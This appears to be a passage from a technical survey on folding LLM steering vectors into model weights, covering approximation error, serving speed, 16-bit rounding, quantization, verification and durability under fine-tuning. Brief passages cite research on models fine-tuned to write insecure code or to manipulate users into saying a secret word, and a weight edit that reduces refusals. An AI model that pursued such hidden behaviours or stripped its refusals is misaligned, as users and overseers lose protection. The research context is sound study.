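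Both changes have rank one, so a low-rank update file can store them. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) also builds rank-one updates from steering vectors, because compact weight changes are easy to combine. For each chosen module, it estimates the expected input from the data that produced the steering vector. It then constructs a weight change whose output points along the steering vector, using singular vectors and values to capture the module's main input directions. A coefficient α sets the strength of the change.

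Both formulas depend on the sample. A token with an unusually large input can receive many times v or, under the first formula, many times −v if m · z is negative. If we fold edits at several layers, we also have to measure each layer's inputs with the earlier folds in place, because those folds change later layers' inputs.

### What a first-order match means

Adila and colleagues compare small weight changes with small activation edits in a gated MLP. Let p be the MLP's input, and write a_G = W_G p, a_U = W_U p and a = σ(a_G) ⊙ a_U. If an edit adds a small Δp to the input, the output changes by approximately

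W_D [(σ′(a_G) ⊙ a_U) ⊙ (W_G Δp) + σ(a_G) ⊙ (W_U Δp)],

where σ′ is the derivative of σ. The first term in the bracket comes from the gate and the second from the other branch. Small changes to the three weight matrices change the output by approximately

(ΔW_D) a + W_D [(σ′(a_G) ⊙ a_U) ⊙ (ΔW_G p) + σ(a_G) ⊙ (ΔW_U p)].

The brackets have the same form, but the edit before the MLP has no counterpart to (ΔW_D)a. An edit after the MLP can supply this term, which is why Adila and colleagues prefer later sites.

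They write that the two expressions differ only by that term, but the brackets agree term by term only if W_G Δp = ΔW_G p and W_U Δp = ΔW_U p. A single vector Δp has to satisfy both equations, which isn't possible for arbitrary weight changes. Folding is easier because it starts from Δp and looks for matching parameters. If Δp is a constant v, biases of W_G v and W_U v reproduce it exactly, so we don't need the expansion.

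When we do need the expansion, it is less accurate for larger edits. In a one-coordinate MLP with SiLU, every weight equal to 1 and p = 1, adding 0.1 to the input raises the output by 0.177, and the expansion predicts 0.166. Adding 1 raises the output by 2.79, but the expansion predicts only 1.66. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their result is local and may fail for large changes.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) has a similar limit. It studies input-dependent steering that adds features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an activation with a small number of active features. Assuming local linearity, it proves that this steering is equivalent to a low-rank weight update with a bias. But a fold needs one matrix and one bias for all inputs, and here both depend on the input. Even the rank changes with the number of active features.

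#### How accurate are trained constants?

The stream edits in Adila and colleagues' main experiment compute W₂W₁h from each token's own activation, so their accuracy isn't evidence about constant edits. A second experiment compared a constant edit, a single trained vector at each layer, with rank-one edits, in which W₂ has one column and W₁ has one row. The table gives the average shortfall from full fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks, in percentage points.

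| Model | Constant vectors | Rank-one edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 | 0.9 |

(The listed accuracies imply 1.4, not 1.7, for the constant vectors on Llama-3.1-8B, because the printed gap on one task doesn't match its scores.) For Qwen3-4B, more than half of the constant vectors' total shortfall comes from one task, evaluating nested lists, where they trail by 11.8 points. The rank-one edits trail by 13.5 points on that task, so letting the edit depend on the input didn't help there.

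If these vectors act at every token, they already fold exactly into biases, like the vectors Sinii and colleagues trained. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can learn a task through a trained constant, not how closely a constant can approximate an existing edit. Training can find a useful constant that is far from the mean effect of any other edit.

Adila and colleagues also tested whether an edit needs to be nonlinear. After instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B with linear edits won 11.00% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, and with nonlinear edits it won 11.34%. The standard errors were about 0.5 points. This suggests that restricting a trained edit to a linear form has little effect on performance.

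### Turning weight updates into constant vectors

A more direct test starts with a weight update and replaces it with constants. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) did this in *First-Order Steering* for low-rank updates trained to produce three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and ornate, archaic language. They multiplied each update k by a strength s_k and calculated how a layer's hidden vector changes as the strengths rise from zero. The derivative with respect to s_k points in the direction that update k initially moves the hidden vector.

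This derivative differs from input to input, so they average it over many prompts and use the mean as the steering vector for behaviour k. By the result above, the mean is the constant closest to the individual derivatives. To combine behaviours, they add the vectors, each multiplied by its strength.

The method makes two errors. The first comes from treating the response to s as a straight line. Kunda and colleagues show that its size is at most

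½ |s|² Σ_i max |H_i|,

where H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of coordinate i with respect to the strengths, and the maximum runs over strengths between zero and s. The second error comes from using one constant for all inputs. Its mean square is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two activations in the sample and Q bounds how fast the derivative changes with the activation. Both bounds use worst cases, so they show what would make the constants more accurate but don't predict how accurate they will be.

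For example, suppose an update changes x to (1 + s)²x, and x is 1 at one token and 3 at another. The derivatives at s = 0 are 2 and 6, so when s = 1 the method adds their mean, 4, at both tokens. The update itself adds 3 and 9. The constant with the lowest mean squared error is the mean of these actual changes, 6. Its error is 9, compared with 13 for a constant of 4. Averaging the actual changes is therefore better for folding a single update at a fixed strength. The derivatives are useful when someone wants to vary strengths or combine behaviours without measuring every combination.

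#### How much of the behaviour survives?

Kunda and colleagues tested three models with every combination of the three styles and used trained classifiers to check whether each response showed the requested styles. With steering at one layer, their vectors produced the requested style in 42.6% of cases on average, compared with 30.3% for the best existing method and 27.4% for ordinary steering vectors computed from average activation differences.

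They also derived vectors at all layers from the same weight updates they tested. The table shows the percentage of responses in the requested style, first with the weight updates and then with the constant vectors.

| Model | Analogies | Bullet points | Ornate language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82.8 → 69.8 | 98.5 → 89.2 | 87.0 → 70.2 | 89.4 → 76.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.5 → 0.3 | 91.2 → 64.1 | 61.3 → 33.4 | 76.7 → 32.6 |
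| Gemma-4-E2B | 62.3 → 0.3 | 93.2 → 55.9 | 50.0 → 45.0 | 68.5 → 33.7 |

The constants keep most of the behaviour on Qwen but lose the analogies almost completely on the other two models. Some of the bullet points that remain may not come from the steering, since even the weakest steering method in the single-layer comparison scored about 33% on bullet points. More constants don't always help. On Mistral, steering at one layer averaged 40.7%, compared with 32.6% for all layers.

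The results don't show how much of the loss comes from the straight-line approximation and how much from using a constant. Repeating the test with the average of the actual changes would separate the two errors. Kunda and colleagues also averaged over user prompts, so the constants may fit the model's own responses less well.

Weight updates can be trained so that constants replace them more accurately. Kunda and colleagues add correction terms to the combined updates and choose the sizes of these terms partly to reduce curvature and variation between inputs. With steering at one layer, this raised the average from 42.6% to 46.4%. The gain was 9.3 points on Qwen, 1.8 on Mistral and 0.2 on Gemma.

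### Do fine-tuned weights already add a constant?

Some weight updates may behave almost like a bias without any special training. Wang and colleagues also trained low-rank weight updates on the tasks they used for steering vectors. Besides the task about risky and safe options, these include one in which Gemma 3 12B is given inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2, and has to say what it is. A rank-64 update to W_D in a single layer often worked as well as or better than updates to the MLPs of all layers.

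They then compared the vectors that this update adds at 40 tokens, the last 20 of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet. The absolute cosine similarities between all pairs were almost always close to one. A rank-64 update could have added vectors in many different directions, so this is evidence that training converged on a single direction.

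High absolute cosine similarity between the vectors added at different tokens is weaker evidence that a bias could replace the update, because the measure ignores both length and sign. An update that adds u at half the tokens and −u at the other half would have an absolute cosine similarity of one for every pair of tokens, yet the best constant approximation to it is zero. Wang and colleagues left out the earliest tokens because the added vectors sometimes spiked in magnitude there. A bias would also act on those tokens, with the same strength as everywhere else.

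They tested the constants directly by extracting a direction from the training example's 20 vectors, either their first principal component or their average after scaling each to length one. They set the strength to the vectors' average component along this direction. If the added vectors all lie on one line, this is the best constant for those 20 tokens.

On the function task, the extracted constants could match the update in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalized less well. Wang and colleagues describe these constants as unconditional. In contrast, the vectors they trained from scratch acted only on the last token before the answer in the risk task, and only on the codename of the function or city in the other tasks. The trained vectors' good scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a bias would work.

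Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the experiment to models that write insecure code or try to make a user say a secret word. They used rank-one updates to W_D in a single layer and tested whether the models could describe what they had learned to do. These are the proportions of responses that showed this self-awareness:

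| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one weight update | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Constant extracted from the update | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Constant trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-one update BA has a single column B, so everything it adds is a multiple of B. The direction is therefore constant by design. The experiment tests whether one strength can replace strengths that vary from token to token. The extracted constants lost between 0.02 and 0.09 on the three tasks where the update scored below 1.00, and the trained constants lost nothing.

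These scores measure only the models' descriptions of their own behaviour. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bozoukov and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the updated and steered models on ordinary text, where a bias would also be active. Adding a constant could produce the same answers about risk as the weight update but change the model's other output differently.

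## What does folding save when a model is served, and what does it give up?

A steering vector adds almost no arithmetic, so folding it saves almost none. In Llama-3.1-8B, W_D turns 14,336 hidden units into 4,096 outputs, which takes 58.7 million multiply-adds per token. Adding a vector to the result takes 4,096 additions, or about 0.007% as many operations. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) estimates that, for a whole model of about this size, one steering vector adds about 0.0002% to the arithmetic of generating a token. Even this is too high, because the formula leaves the MLPs out of the model's total arithmetic.

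Hooks can still slow a model down a lot. According to its developers, one hook-based release of ITI takes about 1.8 times as long to generate text as the ordinary model.

### Why a cheap edit can be slow

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels. *CoRun* (2026) explains that launching each kernel separately takes time on the CPU and in the driver. Serving engines, which run a model for many users at once, avoid most of this overhead by recording the whole series once as a CUDA graph and replaying it with a single launch. They use these graphs mainly during generation, when each step has many short kernels.

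An ordinary PyTorch hook is Python code that runs between kernels. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, note that such hooks run only in eager mode, where the CPU launches kernels one by one. A hook at one layer can therefore slow down all the others. The hook's own kernel must also read the activation from memory and write it back, which moves about four bytes per addition in a 16-bit format.

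Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, measured the slowdown in a steering framework built on vLLM, an open-source serving engine. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers and set every steering vector to zero so steering wouldn't change the output length. The table shows how much generation speed fell compared with unsteered vLLM.

| Steering | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
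|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10.6% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| All layers | 21.3% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 34.4% | 23.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

Adding one vector at each of the 28 layers increases this model's arithmetic by about 0.003%, so nearly all of the slowdown comes from software and memory traffic. Much of the slowdown doesn't depend on the number of steered layers. For a single short request, a token takes 14.8 milliseconds without steering, 16.5 with one steered layer and 18.8 with all 28, so the first layer accounts for 1.7 of the 4.0 added milliseconds.

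In these tests, batching reduced the relative overhead of steering, but *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* reports the opposite for its own implementation of activation steering. On one H100 GPU, a token took about 15 milliseconds with steering and 10 without, and the gap grew when the batch size rose from 1 to 16.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, found smaller slowdowns. They timed Gemma-2-9B on seven tasks, one example at a time:

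| Method | Running time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53 min 12 s | – |
| ITI | 59 min 29 s | 11.8% |
| SADI, which adapts the edit to each input | 55 min 5 s | 3.5% |
| AUSteer, their own method | 54 min 41 s | 2.8% |

AUSteer multiplies at most 100 activation coordinates by fixed factors. If the hook scales the attention heads' outputs this way at every token, the factors can be folded into the columns of W_O, which removes even the 2.8%.

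#### Zero and nearly zero

A fold that rescales or projects existing weights adds no run-time overhead, and neither does a fold into an existing bias, a normalization gain or the embedding rows. The new parameters have the same shapes as the old ones, so the model performs the same operations with different numbers.

A new bias adds almost no overhead. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it takes up about 8 kB and requires 4,096 additions per token. Many matrix-multiplication kernels can add a bias before they write their result to memory, so the addition doesn't need a separate kernel launch or another trip to memory. An engine that adds the bias in a separate step loses part of this advantage. No published work appears to compare the speed of a folded steering vector with that of a hook in the same engine.

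### How well do serving engines support steering?

If a hook runs only in a research library, the main benefit of folding may be access to a faster engine. In the test with long batches, unsteered vLLM generated 7,563 tokens per second. With steering at all layers, EasySteer generated 7,074, while pyreft and repeng, two older frameworks built on Hugging Face's Transformers library, generated 653 and 317. Most of this gap probably comes from the library rather than the edit. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces another steering plug-in for vLLM, describes Transformers as about ten times slower than vLLM even without steering. A folded model can run on the faster engine without any steering software.

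Better support for hooks is making this advantage smaller. Ko and colleagues say that vLLM itself still doesn't let users change a model's internal activations, but their plug-in adds this ability. Its first version subclassed part of the engine. The current one builds the steering operation into the CUDA graph by default, and they report only a small slowdown during generation. (The roughly 20% slowdown in *vLLM-Lens* comes from a test of extracting activations, not of steering.)

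Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, also compile edits into the engine's CUDA graph. They report overheads up to a hundred times lower than those of existing frameworks, and no measurable slowdown from edits that are installed but switched off. They criticize EasySteer because its optimized mode supports only some steering methods, and the rest run much more slowly.

Their survey also suggests that four of ten representative methods for reading or changing activations are candidates for folding, subject to the conditions on the edit and its site. Of the other six, three only read activations, and three change them only when some condition holds. One of these conditional methods checks an activation at layer 12 and adds a vector at layers 15 to 23 if the activation is similar enough to a reference direction. A bias can't implement that condition because it is the same for every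 input.

Even with good plug-ins, folding makes sense when a developer can't choose the engine. They may want to publish a steered model for others to run on phones or in software without hooks, or upload it to a hosting service that accepts only standard checkpoints.

### What a hook can do that a fold can't

With a hook, the strength of an edit is an adjustable setting. The example code in *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, the package page for *vLLM-Lens*, sends the steering vector, its scale, and the layers and token positions to steer with the request. The next request can use different values or no steering.

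To change the strength of a folded edit, we have to change the model itself. For example, raising the strength of a steering vector v from 2 to 3 means adding another v to the bias, and every user of that copy of the model then gets the stronger edit. If the fold created the bias, we can switch the edit off by setting that bias to zero. We can undo a scaling by dividing the weights by the old factors, though this may leave rounding errors. If the fold deleted a coordinate or a direction, we need the original weights to undo it.

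Offering several versions of a folded model also takes more storage than keeping the steering vectors separate. A 16-bit checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B is about 16 GB. A set of steering vectors, one for each layer, takes up about 262 kB in total, so a server could store thousands of sets in less space than a second checkpoint.

#### Different edits in one batch

Serving engines process tokens from many requests together. Blum and colleagues describe how vLLM combines these tokens into one array before each pass through the model. The engine then multiplies every token's vector by the same W_D and adds the same bias.

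Suppose one user wants formal answers and another wants short ones. A hook can add v₁ to the first user's tokens and v₂ to the second's, even if both requests are in the same batch. The *vLLM-Lens* plug-in does this by looking up which tokens belong to which request. With a folded bias, both users get the same vector, either v₁ or v₂. Looking up a different bias for each request in a table would amount to using a hook again.

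Liu and colleagues designed (IA)³ so that one batch could contain examples from different tasks. They argued that a method should ideally leave the model itself unchanged, because otherwise each example would in effect need its own model. Multiplying activations by a different vector for each example takes little computation, so the scaling vectors can stay separate when a server handles many tasks. If it handles only one, the vectors can be merged into the weights.

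A server could also group requests by edit and swap folded weights between batches. Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) warn in *PreFT* that doing this naively reduces throughput and makes users wait longer when many fine-tuned variants share a server.

Keeping the edits separate has its own cost if they are low-rank updates and not single vectors. The GPU must load each user's matrices at every generation step, and it does little arithmetic with them. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues cite a formula for multiplying a batch of b vectors of width d by the first matrix of a shared rank-r update:

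operations per byte = 1 / (1/r + 1/b + 1/d).

For r = 8, b = 32 and d = 4,096, this gives about 6.4 operations per byte, while an H100 needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy. The GPU therefore spends most of the time waiting for memory.

One solution, which a fold can't reproduce, is to edit only the prompt and leave out the update during generation. With 512 different updates on Llama 3.1 70B, this gave almost 1.9 times the throughput of ordinary low-rank updates. On an instruction-following test with Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the score by 3.1 points at rank 1, but by only 0.1 points at rank 64.

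### Rounding in 16-bit weights

Models usually run in 16-bit formats, where rounding can weaken or erase a small edit. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. If we multiply a weight of 1.0 by 1.002, the result is closer to 1.0 than to the next number, 1.0078, so it rounds back to 1.0.

Over a typical row, rounding makes the folded scaling much weaker than the intended 0.2%. Multiplying by 1.002 moves a bfloat16 weight to the next representable number only if the weight is just below a power of two. For example, 1.9922 becomes 2.0, an increase of 0.39%. Only about 4% of the bfloat16 numbers between 1 and 2 change at all, and the pattern repeats between other powers of two. These increases are too rare to make up for the weights that stay the same.

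A hook can have the same problem. If it stores the factor 1.002 in bfloat16, the factor rounds to 1. If it stores the factor precisely but multiplies an activation that the model has already rounded, the product can round back to the old value. The hook avoids this only if it applies the edit before rounding. So a bfloat16 hook isn't a reliable reference for checking a very small edit.

We can reduce rounding error by computing the fold in 32-bit arithmetic and rounding once at the end. Suppose we fold ten edits that each multiply a weight of 1.0 by 1.002. If we round after every edit, the weight stays at 1.0, but if we multiply the factors first, we get 1.0202, which rounds to 1.0234. Factors that are powers of two don't cause rounding errors, barring overflow or underflow, because they change only the exponent.

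Rounding can also erase an added vector. In bfloat16, adding 0.003 to an existing bias of 1.0 gives 1.0 again, and a small vector added to the embedding rows can be lost in the same way. A new bias can store a small vector accurately, because the rounding error shrinks with the size of each entry.

Even a correctly stored bias can give a slightly different result from the hook, because the additions happen in a different order. Suppose one coordinate of the stream is 100, where bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart, and both the layer's output and the steering vector are 0.2. If the hook adds the vector after the layer's output has joined the stream, each addition gives 100.2 and rounds back to 100. The fold adds the two small numbers first, and the total of 100.4 rounds to 100.5, which is closer to the exact answer than the hook's 100.

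### Merging into quantized weights

Quantized models store weights as small integers with shared scales. Suppose a row holds the 4-bit integers 7 and −3 with a scale of 0.1, so its weights are 0.7 and −0.3. To double the row, we change the scale to 0.2 and keep the integers the same. The fold is exact as long as the format can store the new scale. If a row has several scales for different groups of weights, we can multiply all of them by the same factor.

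Scaling a column is harder. If we double only the first weight, the row should become 1.4 and −0.3. With integers from −7 to 7, representing 1.4 requires raising the scale to 0.2. Dividing the second weight by this scale gives −1.5, which rounds to −2. The second weight therefore becomes −0.4, a change of a third, although the edit should have left it alone.

A different exact fold may therefore help. For instance, the (IA)³ vector for the hidden units usually goes into the columns of W_D, but in a standard gated MLP it can also go into the rows of W_U, where it can multiply the scales.

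A projection edit changes the weights by different proportions, so multiplying the quantization scales isn't enough. We would have to turn the integers back into ordinary numbers, apply the edit and quantize again, which adds a second round of rounding errors. Changes smaller than half a quantization step can vanish. If the original 16-bit checkpoint is available, it is better to fold the edit into it and then quantize.

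Steering vectors avoid most of this because quantized layers usually store biases separately, at higher precision. But if the model also quantizes its activations, the vector may push them outside the ranges that the quantization software measured on the unsteered model. We would then have to remeasure those ranges with the edit in place.

A hook doesn't change the quantized weights. Feng and colleagues applied AUSteer to a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B and raised its accuracy on three commonsense reasoning tasks by 0.6 to 1.8 points. On one of these tasks, the running time rose from 3 minutes 46 seconds to 3 minutes 54 seconds.

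### How to verify a fold

Rounding can hide a mistake in the algebra, so we should test the algebra before the deployed model. *SPARE* (2026), a method for compressing a model's memory, checks its CUDA-graph code with a similar comparison. It runs the graph and the ordinary eager code from the same starting states on the same tokens, then compares the internal states and output logits.

For a fold, the procedure could be:

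1. Load the original model and the folded model in 32-bit precision, and turn off any GPU setting that uses less precise multiplication.
2. Give both models the same token sequences, with the hook acting at every token of the original. Include long prompts, chat markers and several turns, and test generation with the cache on.
3. Compare the logits at every position. Don't compare freely generated texts, because one different token can change everything after it.
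4. If the logits differ by more than rounding can explain, compare the activations layer by layer to find where the difference starts.
5. Convert the folded model to the format in which it will run, load it in the actual serving engine and compare its logits with the 32-bit reference.

In step 3, it helps to divide the largest difference between the folded and hooked logits by the largest difference between the hooked and unedited logits. The result should be close to zero. If it is one, the loader may have ignored the new bias, which would leave the folded model the same as the unedited one. If we fold into an embedding that also serves as the unembedding, we should compare probabilities instead, because that fold can shift all the logits.

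Step 5 needs a different standard, because the lower precision changes even the unedited model. We can measure how far the unedited model's logits move when we convert it to the same format. If the folded model's logits move much further, the conversion has probably damaged the edit. Repeating the behavioural test after conversion also helps, because small differences in logits can change answers when two tokens are almost equally likely.

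### Does a folded edit survive fine-tuning?

People often fine-tune a model after downloading it. To test how this affects edits in the weights, Glass and colleagues edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and trained all their weights further. One experiment used 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and another used about 420 steps of reinforcement learning with a model that scored the answers. Neither dataset was chosen to undo the edits.

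For the brevity edit, they measured the mean number of tokens in answers to 300 requests for a brief summary:

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
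| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

On average, the edit kept most of its effect, but the models differed widely after supervised fine-tuning. Two Llama models gave even shorter answers, while SOLAR's answers returned to their original length. The edit survived reinforcement learning in all five models. That training alone can't explain the short answers, because unedited models given the same training produced answers averaging 95.9 tokens. Glass and colleagues don't report answer lengths for unedited models after supervised fine-tuning, so we can't separate the effect of that training from the loss of the edit.

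Another edit, which made models less likely to refuse requests, lost most of its effect after supervised fine-tuning but almost none after reinforcement learning.

The change to the weights survived even where the behaviour came back. Write E for the change that the edit made to the weights and U for the later change from fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues measured how much of E the fine-tuning reversed as

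−(U · E) / |E|²,

where the dot product runs over all the entries of the matrices. This equals one if fine-tuning exactly undoes the edit and zero if it changes the weights in a perpendicular direction. Across 20 runs covering both edits, the largest value was 0.79% and the mean was 0.09%.

The fraction can't be larger than |U|/|E|, so a fine-tuning update that is 1% as long as the edit can reverse at most 1% of it, whatever the update's direction. A small value therefore doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning avoided the edit. But Glass and colleagues also compared directions, and found that the part of the update that wrote along the steering direction was almost perpendicular to the weights that the edit had changed there, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.071. They conclude that the models recovered their old behaviour by other routes, although they didn't trace them.

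So finding the edit in a fine-tuned checkpoint doesn't tell us whether it still works. Glass and colleagues recommend retesting the behaviour after any further training. Where hooks are available, they prefer to steer at run time, because the vector can then be recomputed for the fine-tuned model. A developer who needs a fold can get a similar benefit by fine-tuning before folding, but can't control what users do with a published checkpoint.

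Glass and colleagues tested only edits to weight matrices, so it is unknown whether a steering vector folded into a bias would last as well. They left quantization for later work, but they cite evidence that it can restore knowledge a model was trained to forget, and suggest that it might similarly weaken embedded steering.
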